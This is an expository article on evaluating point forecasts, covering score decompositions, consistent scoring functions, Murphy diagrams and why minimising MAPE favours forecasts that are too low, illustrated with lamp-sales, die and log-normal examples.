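Uncertainty is the expected score of a constant forecast at the overall mean. Miscalibration measures how far the forecasts are from the average outcomes that follow them. A model is calibrated if, over all the months in which it forecasts 200, sales average 200, and likewise for every other number it issues. Discrimination measures how much those average outcomes vary from one forecast to another, so it is high when the model separates good months from bad ones, whatever numbers it attaches to them. For squared error and a model's forecast $X$,

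$$\mathbb{E}(Y - X)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big(X - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big)^2$$

Suppose a model uses the hotel's message but forecasts 200 lamps for bulk-order months and 60 for the rest. Both forecasts are too low, since sales average 300 and 73.3. The table compares this model with two calibrated ones.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected squared error |
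|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 96 | 5,384 | 0 | 0 | 5,384 |
| 200 or 60 | 5,384 | 4,624 | 1,160 | 1,920 |
| 300 or 73.3 | 5,384 | 4,624 | 0 | 760 |

The model that always forecasts 96 is unbiased but provides no useful information. The model that forecasts either 200 or 60 is biased in every month, yet its squared error is barely a third as large. Its bias is also easy to correct, because replacing each forecast with the average outcome that followed it gives the third row.

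Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, give the decomposition a new form that holds for every Bregman function. In the older general version, each of the last two terms was a difference between two average scores, both calculated from the actual outcomes. Delong and Wüthrich prove that each term is a single score in which the recalibrated forecast, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, takes the place of the outcome:

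$$\text{miscalibration} = \mathbb{E}\,S\big(X, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) \qquad \text{discrimination} = \mathbb{E}\,S\big(\mathbb{E}[Y], \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big)$$

Individual outcomes now matter only through their conditional mean, which makes the two terms easier to interpret when some outcomes are extreme. The new form is also easy to calculate by hand. For the 200-or-60 model, miscalibration under QLIKE is 0.1 × 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.022, or about 0.029, and two thirds of it comes from the ordinary months. Under squared error, miscalibration is 1,160, of which 1,000 comes from the bulk-order months. An analyst who fixes the largest source of miscalibration first would start with the ordinary months under QLIKE and the bulk-order months under squared error.

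Delong and Wüthrich use their result to criticise a measure that insurers increasingly use. The measure sorts policies by predicted premium and plots the cumulative shares of predicted and true premiums as two curves. The area between the curves (ABC) is meant to measure miscalibration, but positive and negative areas cancel when the curves cross. In one of their examples, the true mean $Z$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that predicts $0.05 + 0.9Z$ has an ABC of 0.017. A model that predicts $Z + 0.1\cos(2\pi Z)$ has an ABC of exactly zero, although its mean squared miscalibration is six times as large as the first model's.

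With real data the analyst has to estimate the average outcome for each forecast, usually by regressing outcomes on forecasts. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, do this with a straight-line regression for forecasts of the daily variance of a stock-index future from 2008 to 2022. One model, HAR, uses trading data from within each day, and the other, GARCH, is a standard baseline. They scored both by QLIKE:

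| Model | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 8.473 | 6.732 | 0.034 | 1.775 |
| GARCH | 8.473 | 5.951 | 0.000 | 2.522 |

A conventional calibration test rejects HAR and accepts GARCH, so an analyst who relied on it would discard the more accurate model. Dimitriadis and Puke see the same risk in banking regulation, which relies on calibration tests for forecasts of extreme losses. In their data, only one of three methods passed, a crude one that takes the 1 per cent quantile of the past 250 trading days, and it had the worst pinball loss.

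### When two consistent scores disagree

The main objection to relying on consistency is that infinitely many scores are consistent and, like proper scoring rules, they can rank two imperfect models differently even with unlimited data. Suppose one forecaster predicts lamp sales of 80 and another predicts 115. The first has the lower expected squared error (5,640 against 5,745), but the second has the lower expected QLIKE (0.215 against 0.218).

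Consistency guarantees that 96 beats both wrong forecasts, but it determines which of them is worse only when both err on the same side of the mean. In that case the nearer forecast does at least as well under every consistent score, a property that *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls order sensitivity. When the forecasts lie on opposite sides, the ranking depends on how the score weighs a shortfall against an excess. Over a long test set, two imperfect models will almost always err in opposite directions in some months.

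*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives three conditions under which the model with the lower MSE also has the lower expected score under every Bregman function. One model must have all the information that the other has, neither may contain estimation error, and both must be correctly specified, which means that they can reproduce the conditional mean given their information. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the choice of Bregman function, and real forecasts seldom meet all three.

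Patton demonstrates each failure with simulated data, using a family of Bregman functions with a parameter $a$. Negative values of $a$ shift the weight towards low outcomes, and positive values shift it towards high outcomes. As $a$ approaches 0, the scores approach squared error.

- For estimation error, he simulated a series that depends on its own last five values and fitted two models to the most recent 36 observations. The model with five past values has the correct form but more parameters to estimate, and it wins near squared error. The model with only two past values wins once $a$ is more than about 0.4 from zero in either direction.
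- For differing information, one forecaster receives a warning of a rare crisis, which comes 5 per cent of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. The other knows about a regular fluctuation of 1 up or down. Both forecast the correct conditional mean given what they know. The crisis forecaster does better when low outcomes carry more weight, and the other does better when high outcomes do.
- For misspecification, he compared two crude rules, "the same as last time" and "the average of the last two values". The first wins near squared error and the second wins further from it.

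Misspecification also affects training. In Patton's example, a forecaster fits a straight line to an outcome that depends on the square of an input. When the input has mean 1 and variance 1, the best-fitting slope is 2 under squared error, 1 with $a = -0.5$, and 4 with $a = 0.25$. Each line is the best linear approximation to the conditional mean under its own consistent score. If the model could represent the curve, every Bregman function would lead to the same fit, given enough data.

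This disagreement is milder than the one between squared error and absolute error. Scores that target the mean can rank flawed forecasts differently, but a correct conditional mean that uses all the available information ranks first under each of them. Under a score with a different target, even a correct mean can lose, as the lamp's did under absolute error, and better modelling does not fix that.

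### Forecast dominance and Murphy diagrams

Sometimes one forecast is better under every consistent score. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) uses the term dominance for this. Checking infinitely many scores one at a time is impossible, but Ehm and colleagues found a shortcut. They show that every score consistent for the mean is a weighted sum of very simple ones, one for each threshold $\theta$:

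$$S_\theta(x, y) = \begin{cases} |y - \theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each elementary score measures the loss from one investment decision. An investor can pay $\theta$ for a project that will return $y$, and she invests if her forecast $x$ is higher than $\theta$. Suppose the project costs 90. If she forecasts 115 and it returns 80, she invests and loses 10. If she forecasts 80 and it returns 120, she stays out and misses a gain of 30. If the forecast and return are both above 90, or both below, she makes the right decision and the penalty is zero.

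Bregman functions differ only in the weights they give to the thresholds. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. Patton's family gives threshold $\theta$ the weight $\theta^{b-2}$, so under QLIKE a threshold of 50 counts four times as much as a threshold of 100. The forecast of 80 lost to 115 under QLIKE because QLIKE puts more weight on cheaper projects. Forecasting 80 leads to the wrong decision on average for projects that cost between 80 and 96, while forecasting 115 does so for projects that cost between 96 and 115.

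A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score of each model against $\theta$. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model dominates. If the curves cross, at least two consistent scores rank the models differently, and the diagram shows for which decisions each model is better. The area under a curve is half the model's MSE. With a finite test set, the analyst only needs to compare the curves at the values either model forecast, and just below them.

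Ehm and colleagues compared surveys of professional forecasters and consumers on expected US inflation over 129 quarters. The professionals had better average scores at low thresholds, and the consumers had better ones at high thresholds. The authors suggest that the consumers' forecasts better matched the high inflation that lasted until 1992. But in predicting whether the economy was in recession over 186 quarters, the professionals had a better average score than a statistical model at every threshold.

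Dominance may be uncommon when there are many forecasters. Ehm and colleagues also examined an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 yes/no events, in which only three of the 45 possible pairs showed dominance. For two calibrated models, dominance requires that two curves describing the spread of their forecasts do not cross, which Delong and Wüthrich consider very rare in practice.

Even a clear gap between two curves may be due to chance. In the inflation example, the 95 per cent confidence bands around the difference between the surveys include zero at every threshold, so the data do not show that either survey is better for any of these decisions. Dimitriadis and Puke compared the same surveys and found that calibration was similar but the professionals had significantly better discrimination, a difference that was not visible in the overall scores. *Testing Forecast Accuracy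 of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) proposes a test of whether one forecast beats another under all consistent scores, which is most useful when nobody knows which score the forecasters were trying to minimise.

Patton found that, under squared error, the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts beat those of professional forecasters, which beat those of consumers. The order changed under Bregman functions that penalise errors in one direction more heavily. Because rankings can disagree in this way, he argues that asking forecasters for the mean is not enough, and that whoever commissions the forecasts should announce the exact score in advance. Forecasters with imperfect models could then fit them to that score.

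Ehm and colleagues agree that the score should be public whenever forecasters are paid by results, but they point out that many forecasts have no single user whose costs could determine the score. For example, a national weather service issues the same temperature forecast to farmers, airlines and power companies. A Murphy diagram lets the service compare two forecasting methods without choosing among these users.

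## The asymmetries of a percentage error

Because the absolute percentage error (APE) divides by the outcome, a miss of the same size produces a larger APE when the outcome is smaller. Forecasters have argued for about forty years over whether this means APE penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different pairs of errors.

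### Four pairs of errors

| Comparison | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| Sales are 100 and the forecast misses by 50 | Forecast 150: 50% | Forecast 50: 50% |
| The forecast is 100 and sales differ from it by 50 | Sales 50: 100% | Sales 150: 33% |
| Sales are 100 and the forecast is off by a factor of two | Forecast 200: 100% | Forecast 50: 50% |
| Sales are 100 and the forecast is as wrong as it can be | No limit | Forecast 0: 100% |

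When sales are fixed at 100, APE is symmetric, because a forecast that misses by 50 has an APE of 50% whether it is too high or too low. Goodwin and Lawton pointed this out in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999) and showed that the "symmetric" variant proposed as a fix is itself asymmetric. In any single month, dividing by sales does not change which of two forecasts is closer, so APE and absolute error always rank them the same way. MAPE and MAE can disagree only when they are averaged over months with different sales.

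When the forecast is fixed and sales vary, misses of the same size give different percentage errors. Makridakis (1993) argued against MAPE with a similar example, in which he swapped the two numbers. A forecast of 100 for an actual value of 150 gives an error of 33 per cent, and a forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100 gives an error of 50 per cent. The consultancy STATWORX objects that the errors differ only because the actual values differ, whatever the direction of the error. That is correct, but a forecaster has to choose her forecast before she knows the outcome. If she forecasts sales of 100 lamps, her error is 100 per cent if sales are 50 and 33 per cent if they are 150.

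Percentage error also differs between forecasts that are too high and too low by the same factor. A forecast of double the actual sales has an error of 100 per cent, and a forecast of half has an error of 50 per cent. For a factor of ten, the errors are 900 and 90 per cent. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, met the same problem when they measured how far managers had changed their software's forecasts. A manager who doubles a forecast from 10 to 20 raises it by 100 per cent, but one who halves it from 20 to 10 lowers it by only 50 per cent. Davydenko and Fildes switched to the logarithm of the ratio, which gives both changes the same size. Absolute error, measured in lamps, has the same asymmetry. If sales are 100, a forecast of 200 misses by 100 and a forecast of 50 misses by 50.

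The last row of the table gives the best-known argument. Forecasts of sales or costs do not go below zero, so a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, used this cap to illustrate their claim that MAPE penalises forecasts above the actual value more heavily. Always forecasting zero gives a MAPE of exactly 100 per cent, which, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) observe in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, beats any model whose MAPE is higher. When the die came up 1, 4, 2 and 1, the forecast of 3.5 had a MAPE of 147 per cent, so forecasting zero would have scored better, even though no die can show zero.

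Even specialists have confused the direction of the asymmetry. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman traces the dispute and believes that Armstrong (1985) was the first to notice that MAPE favours low estimates. He also admits a mistake in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006). He and Koehler wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily, but they defined the error as actual minus forecast, so a positive error is a forecast that is too low.

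*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) makes the same mistake. It uses MAPE as its main criterion for choosing a model, partly on the grounds that MAPE penalises under-forecasting more than over-forecasting. None of the four comparisons supports this. A reader who believed it would check whether the winning model's prices are too high, when they are more likely to be too low.

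### Zeros, small outcomes and where the scale starts

If a product sells nothing in a month, any forecast above zero has an infinite APE, and the APE of a zero forecast is 0/0, which is undefined. Hyndman and Koehler tried four simple methods on three real series. Two of the series, Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant in large containers, include zeros, so MAPE can't be used on them. Hyndman and Koehler stress that such series are not unusual.

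*Foundation or Formula?* reports the same problem with simulated products that had a 30 per cent chance of selling in any month. Such a product has about a one in two million chance of selling in all twelve months of the test period, and MAPE was undefined for all 800 of these series.

Mean absolute percentage error is undefined when any month has zero sales, but an analyst who sees this can choose another measure. Some forecasting packages instead leave out those months and average the rest, which can distort the ranking of models. Kolassa, answering a question on the statistics site Cross Validated, objects that this treats forecasts of 100 and 1,000 as equally good when nothing sells.

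Suppose a product sells 10 units in half of all months and none in the others, and MAPE is calculated only over the months with sales. A model that always forecasts 10 has a MAPE of zero. A model that forecasts 9 in the months with sales and 0 in the rest has a MAPE of 10 per cent, so it ranks worse, although its mean absolute error is 0.5 units against 5. MAPE usually favours forecasts that are too low, but here it favours one that is too high.

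The evaluation of *Hopformer* (2026), a neural network for time series, continues this practice by calculating MAPE only on nonzero outcomes. Every model is scored on the same cases, so the comparison is even, but outcomes close to zero stay in. A forecast of 5 is therefore ignored if the outcome is 0 but has an error of 49,900 per cent if the outcome is 0.01.

Outcomes near zero do more damage than exact zeros because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose the shop sells 100 lamps in each of nine months and a single lamp in the tenth:

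| | Miss in each of the nine normal months | Miss in the tenth month | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 54.5% |
| Model B | 20 | 1 | 18.1 | 28% |

Model A is four times as accurate in nine months out of ten, but model B has about half the MAPE. The tenth month accounts for 92 per cent of A's total percentage error. The average is also sensitive to that month's sales. If the shop had sold two lamps that month and A had still missed by 5, A's MAPE would have been 29.5 per cent.

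Real data show the same sensitivity. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a model of bicycle hire in Seoul misses by 14.6 bicycles on average. An error of that size is 2 per cent of the rentals in an hour with 700 and 73 per cent in an hour with 20, so the quiet hours dominate the MAPE.

Davydenko and Fildes studied 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 household and personal care products. Only 4 per cent of the actual values were zero, but they advise against percentage errors for such data because low demand produces many extreme percentages. They also cite earlier studies in which managers' adjustments improved accuracy by the median APE but worsened it by the MAPE. A few extreme percentages could explain the conflict, because they can raise the MAPE sharply with little effect on the median.

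MAPE can, however, rank forecasting methods more consistently than RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy divided 90 annual and 101 quarterly series, mostly economic, into subsamples and ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods on each one. The average correlation between the subsamples' rankings was 0.50 for MAPE, 0.40 for the median APE and only 0.20 for RMSE. Economic totals seldom come near zero, and the series with the largest numbers dominate an RMSE calculated across series.

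MAPE also depends on where the scale starts. Counting lamps in pairs does not affect it, because the factor of two cancels, but moving the zero point does. An error of one degree at 10 °C is 10 per cent. In kelvin the same temperature is 283.15, and the same error is 0.35 per cent. This can reverse a ranking. The table compares two models on a day of 2 °C and a day of 20 °C:

| | Error on the cold day | Error on the warm day | MAPE in Celsius | MAPE in kelvin |
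|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 degree | 4 degrees | 35% | 0.86% |
| Model B | 2 degrees | 1 degree | 52.5% | 0.53% |

Percentage errors make sense only for quantities such as sales, costs or weights, where zero means none of the quantity. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly come across papers at leading AI conferences that use MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1. Zero lies in the middle of that range, so errors on the most typical values may count the most.

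### Why the cap does not explain the bias

Kolassa's answer also gives the usual explanation of why minimising MAPE leads to low forecasts, which is that under-forecasts have percentage errors of at most 100 per cent, while over-forecasts have no limit. He adds that the point needs more thought and requires looking at the whole distribution of outcomes. STATWORX rejects the explanation, arguing that the cap does not overweight any error because errors beyond it are impossible.

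Absolute error supports STATWORX's point. If the shop sells 100 lamps, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100, while a forecast that is too high can miss by any number. Squared error is similarly capped at 10,000 for low forecasts. Yet the best forecast is the median under absolute error and the mean under squared error, so a cap on one side is not enough to pull the best forecast below both the median and the mean.

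The APE of a forecast that is too low is capped at 100 per cent whatever the outcome, whereas the cap on its absolute error grows with the outcome. Forecasting zero gives an absolute error of 300 lamps when the shop sells 300 and 40 when it sells 40, but an APE of 100 per cent both times. MAPE is the mean absolute error with a weight of $1/y$ on each case. Missing by one lamp gives an APE of 2.5 per cent in a month with sales of 40 and a third of a per cent in a month with sales of 300, so the same miss counts 7.5 times as much in the smaller month.

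Within a month the weight is the same for errors in both directions, as Goodwin and Lawton's comparison requires. But any given forecast is too high when sales turn out low and too low when sales turn out high. Over-forecasts therefore come with small denominators and under-forecasts with large ones. Suppose sales will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability:

| Forecast | APE if sales are 50 | APE if sales are 150 | Expected APE | Expected absolute error |
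|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 50 |
| 100 | 100% | 33% | 67% | 50 |
| 150 | 200% | 0% | 100% | 50 |

Suppose lamp sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. Every forecast from 50 to 150 has the same expected absolute error, and the mean, 100, has the lowest expected squared error. Expected absolute percentage error is lowest at a forecast of 50, because each lamp added to the forecast raises the error by 2 percentage points if sales are 50 and lowers it by only 0.67 points if they are 150.

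The bias toward low forecasts does not depend on the cap. If sales are equally likely to be 100 or 110, no forecast between the two can be off by more than 10 per cent, but the expected APE is still lower for 100 (4.5 per cent) than for 110 (5 per cent). The bias is much smaller here because the two weights, 1/100 and 1/110, are nearly equal. When outcomes vary little relative to their size, MAPE and MAE rank models in almost the same way.

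The asymmetry is not always to blame for a surprising ranking. *Foundation or Formula?* attributes a reordering of methods on simulated seasonal series with a level of about 100 to the asymmetry of MAPE. By MAPE, the best method was the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, and Google's TimesFM-3 came second. By the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), an automatic version of the classical ARIMA method was best on every series length from 48 months upwards. But the MAPE figures combine all four series lengths, including 24 months, on which ARIMA did badly. Averaging the paper's MASE figures over the same four lengths gives 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for ARIMA, the same order as by MAPE.

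## The forecast that minimises MAPE

When lamp sales were equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 50 had the lowest expected percentage error. The same calculation gives the forecast that minimises this error for any positive quantity.

Let the outcome $Y$ have density $f$. The expected APE of a forecast $x$ is an integral over the outcomes below the forecast plus an integral over the outcomes above it:

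$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{|x - Y|}{Y} = \int_0^x \frac{x - y}{y} f(y)\,dy + \int_x^\infty \frac{y - x}{y} f(y)\,dy$$

Raising $x$ by one unit adds $1/y$ to the percentage error for every outcome below the forecast and takes $1/y$ off it for every outcome above. The derivative is therefore

$$\int_0^x \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy - \int_x^\infty \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

(Moving the limits of the integrals adds nothing, because the error is zero at $y = x$.) As $x$ rises, the left integral grows and the right one shrinks, so the derivative never falls, and the expected APE is lowest where it equals zero:

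$$\int_0^x \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy = \int_x^\infty \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

Dividing $f(y)/y$ by its integral, $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$, gives a new density, which is $f$ reweighted by $1/y$. The $x$ that solves the equation has half of the new density's probability on each side. The optimal point forecast under APE is therefore the median of the new density, which is called the median of order −1 of $f$.

For a table of outcomes like the lamp's, the integrals become sums:

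| Units sold | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability divided by units, × 1,000 | 6.25 | 3.33 | 3.13 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Reweighted probability | 42.5% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 11.3% | 2.3% |

The cumulative reweighted probability passes one half at 60 lamps, so the shop minimises its expected MAPE by forecasting 60. That forecast has an expected APE of 36.8 per cent, compared with 45.7 per cent for the median of 80 and 62.8 per cent for the mean of 96. The bulk order supplies almost a third of the mean but hardly affects the MAPE-optimal forecast because its weight is so small.

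The median of order −1, which minimises MAPE, is never above the ordinary median. Every outcome below the ordinary median has a larger weight than every outcome above it, so reweighting can only move probability downwards. The median of order −1 can be above the mean, however. Suppose a machine makes 100 parts on nine days out of ten and 50 on the day it breaks down. Its mean output is 95, but the forecast that minimises MAPE is 100. Sales data are rarely left-skewed like this, and their MAPE optimum is normally below both the median and the mean.

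More than one forecast can minimise expected APE. In *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) give an example where the outcome is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The distribution is symmetric, with a mean and median of 2, but every forecast from 1 to 2 has the same minimum expected APE of 40 per cent. They break such ties by taking the midpoint, here 1.5.

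### What a weight does to the target

Gneiting derives the median of order −1 from a general theorem about weighted scores. Suppose a scoring function $S$ is consistent for a functional $T$, and an analyst multiplies every penalty by a weight $w(y)$ that depends only on the outcome. The weighted score is then consistent for a different functional, which applies $T$ to a reweighted distribution $F^{(w)}$:

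$$T^{(w)}(F) = T\big(F^{(w)}\big), \qquad F^{(w)} \text{ has density } \frac{w(y)\,f(y)}{\mathbb{E}_F[w(Y)]}$$

The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[w(Y)\,S(x, Y)\big] = \int S(x, y)\,w(y) f(y)\,dy = \mathbb{E}_F[w(Y)] \cdot \mathbb{E}_{F^{(w)}} S(x, Y)$$

The factor $\mathbb{E}_F[w(Y)]$ does not depend on the forecast, so the forecast that minimises the expected score under $F^{(w)}$ also minimises the expected weighted score under $F$. The theorem requires this factor to be finite. If the original score is strictly consistent, the weighted score is too.

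Absolute error is consistent for the median. APE is absolute error weighted by $1/y$, so its target is the median of the distribution reweighted by $1/y$, called the median of order $-1$. More generally, for a forecast $x$ and outcome $y$, the optimal forecast under the score $|1 - (y/x)^\beta|$ is the median of order $\beta$, which is the median after reweighting by $y^\beta$. Setting $\beta = -1$ gives APE. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weights become equal and the target becomes the ordinary median.

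The effect of a weight is easy to overlook because similar adjustments are harmless. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) notes that a consistent score keeps its properties when an analyst multiplies it by a positive constant or adds a function of the outcome. Reporting the MAE in dozens of lamps, for instance, leaves the best forecast at the median. Dividing by the outcome can change the best forecast because the divisor varies with the outcome, which the forecaster doesn't know when she chooses a number.

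The same thing happens with other scores that divide by a quantity calculated from the outcomes. Hydrologists often grade river-flow models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which divides the squared errors over a period by the variation in the observed flow. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) adapts the weighting theorem to outcomes made up of several numbers, such as a series of flows. The target is a weighted mean in which periods of steady flow count for more than periods with floods.

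### Squaring the percentage error

Since squared error rewards the mean, an analyst might hope to get back to the mean by squaring the percentage errors before averaging them. This makes the bias worse. The squared percentage error $(x - y)^2/y^2$ is the squared error with a weight of $1/y^2$, so its optimal forecast is the mean of the distribution reweighted by $1/y^2$:

$$x^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \cdot Y^{-2}]}{\mathbb{E}[Y^{-2}]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/Y]}{\mathbb{E}[1/Y^2]}$$

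Park and Stefanski (1998), in *Relative-error prediction*, derived this formula before the general theorem existed, and tried methods based on it by predicting counties' gasoline sales from their populations. The optimum is below the mean whenever the outcome varies. For the lamp it is 55.3 units, lower than the 60 that minimises MAPE.

Jones, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Relative error prediction via kernel regression smoothers*, split the expected score in the same way as the variance identity splits the expected squared error:

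$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{Y - x}{Y}\right)^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/Y]^2}{\mathbb{E}[1/Y^2]} + \mathbb{E}[1/Y^2]\,(x - x^*)^2$$

No forecast can change the first two terms, and the last is the penalty for missing $x^*$. For the lamp, the unavoidable part is 0.19. A forecast of the true mean, 96, scores 0.63, so more than two thirds of its score comes from being 41 lamps above $x^*$, a target the user probably did not ask for.

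### A fair die

In *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, Kolassa and Martin (2011) use a die to demonstrate the bias. The six faces are equally likely, so the weights for one to six are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. Half the total is 1.225. Face one has a weight of 1, and faces one and two together have 1.5, so the median of order −1 is 2.

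| Forecast | Expected APE | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 9.17 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 51.7% | 5.17 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 60.8% | 3.17 | 1.50 |
| 3.5 (mean) | 71.0% | 2.92 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 81.1% | 3.17 | 1.50 |

Always forecasting 2 gives the lowest expected MAPE, although 2 is too low on two rolls out of three and its expected squared error is 77 per cent higher than that of the mean. Even a forecast of 1, which can never be too high, has a lower expected MAPE than the mean. According to SAS, a software company, forecasters who can do this calculation and whose only objective is a low MAPE will purposely forecast too low, which may lead to chronic inventory shortages.

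Every fair die has the same spread, so we need a distribution with an adjustable spread to show how the bias depends on the amount of uncertainty.

### A log-normal quantity

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If that distribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the quantity has a median of $e^{\mu}$ and a mean of $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$. Sales and costs often look roughly like this, with many moderate values and a few very large ones.

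To find the MAPE optimum, write $t = \ln y$. Dividing the density by $y$ multiplies it by $e^{-t}$, and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(t - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - t = -\frac{\big(t - (\mu - \sigma^2)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The reweighted density is therefore log-normal too, with the same $\sigma$ and with $\mu - \sigma^2$ in place of $\mu$. Its median, $e^{\mu - \sigma^2}$, is the forecast that minimises the expected MAPE.

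Take a product whose monthly sales have a median of 100 and $\sigma = 0.8$, so that about two thirds of months fall between 45 and 223. The table gives the expected scores of four forecasts:

| Forecast | | MAPE | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137.7 | Mean, $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$ | 115% | 130 | 86 |
| 100 | Median, $e^{\mu}$ | 79% | 136 | 79 |
| 52.7 | MAPE optimum, $e^{\mu - \sigma^2}$ | 58% | 156 | 92 |
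| 0 | | 100% | 190 | 138 |

Each of the first three forecasts is best under one measure. A forecast of zero is useless for stocking the product, but it has a lower expected MAPE than the true mean.

The figures come from the following formulas, in which $m$ is the mean, $z = (\ln x - \mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives to values below $z$:

$$\text{MAPE} = x\,e^{-\mu + \sigma^2/2}\,\big(2\Phi(z + \sigma) - 1\big) + 1 - 2\Phi(z)$$

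$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{m^2\big(e^{\sigma^2} - 1\big) + (x - m)^2}$$

$$\text{MAE} = x\,\big(2\Phi(z) - 1\big) + m\,\big(1 - 2\Phi(z - \sigma)\big)$$

A forecaster can exploit MAPE without using any of these formulas. *Error measures* describes the temptation to apply a "fudge factor" that cuts every software forecast by, say, 10 per cent. If the software forecasts the mean in this example, the cut lowers the expected MAPE from 115 to 101 per cent and raises the RMSE from 130.4 to 131.1, an increase nobody would notice on a real test set.

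The ratio of the MAPE-optimal forecast to the mean depends only on $\sigma$:

$$\frac{e^{\mu - \sigma^2}}{e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}} = e^{-1.5\,\sigma^2}$$

| $\sigma$ | Two thirds of outcomes, if the median is 100 | MAPE optimum below the mean by | MAPE of the mean | Lowest possible MAPE | Outcomes above the MAPE optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 to 111 | 1.5% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 74 to 135 | 13% | 26% | 24% | 62% |
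| 0.5 | 61 to 165 | 31% | 50% | 38% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 45 to 223 | 62% | 115% | 58% | 79% |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, which might describe tomorrow's electricity load for a large region, the choice between MAPE and squared error hardly matters. At $\sigma = 0.3$, a MAPE-optimal forecast is an eighth too low for a user who wants the mean. Because the exponent contains $\sigma^2$, doubling $\sigma$ roughly quadruples the bias while it is small. Forecasts for next year are less certain than forecasts for next week, so a forecaster who minimises MAPE will set her distant forecasts further below the mean, and they may show a decline in sales that she does not expect.

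The last two columns are linked. For any continuous quantity, multiplying out the integrals for the expected APE and using the condition for the optimum gives

$$\text{lowest MAPE} = P(Y > x^*) - P(Y < x^*)$$

At $\sigma = 0.8$ the lowest possible MAPE is 79 minus 21 per cent, or 58 per cent. A forecaster who achieves it therefore forecasts too low about four times out of five.

For log-normal quantities, the MAPE optimum is also the mode. Rostami-Tabar describes the optimum as approximately the mode for skewed distributions, but the approximation can be poor. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* uses a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68. Its density is $y\,e^{-y}$, which has its mode at 1. Dividing the density by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, whose median, the MAPE optimum, is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

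### When the best forecast is almost zero

The derivation assumed that $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$ is finite. If very small outcomes are too likely, this expectation is infinite, so the reweighted density and its median do not exist.

If sales are equally likely to take any value between a minimum $\delta$ and 100, the reweighted density is proportional to $1/y$, and its median is $\sqrt{100\,\delta}$.

| Minimum $\delta$ | Mean | MAPE-optimal forecast |
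|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 50.0 | 0.1 |

Lowering the minimum from 1 to 0.01 changes the distribution by only about 1 per cent, but it cuts the best forecast to a tenth of its previous value. If the minimum is zero, every positive forecast has an infinite expected APE. A forecast of zero has an expected APE of 100 per cent, so it is the best forecast if zero is allowed.

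de Myttenaere and colleagues work out when this happens. What matters is how fast the probability of an outcome below $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. If it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as it does when all values down to zero are equally likely, $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$ is infinite. If it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$ is finite. The exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times, is among the infinite cases, whereas a log-normal quantity never is, however large its $\sigma$.

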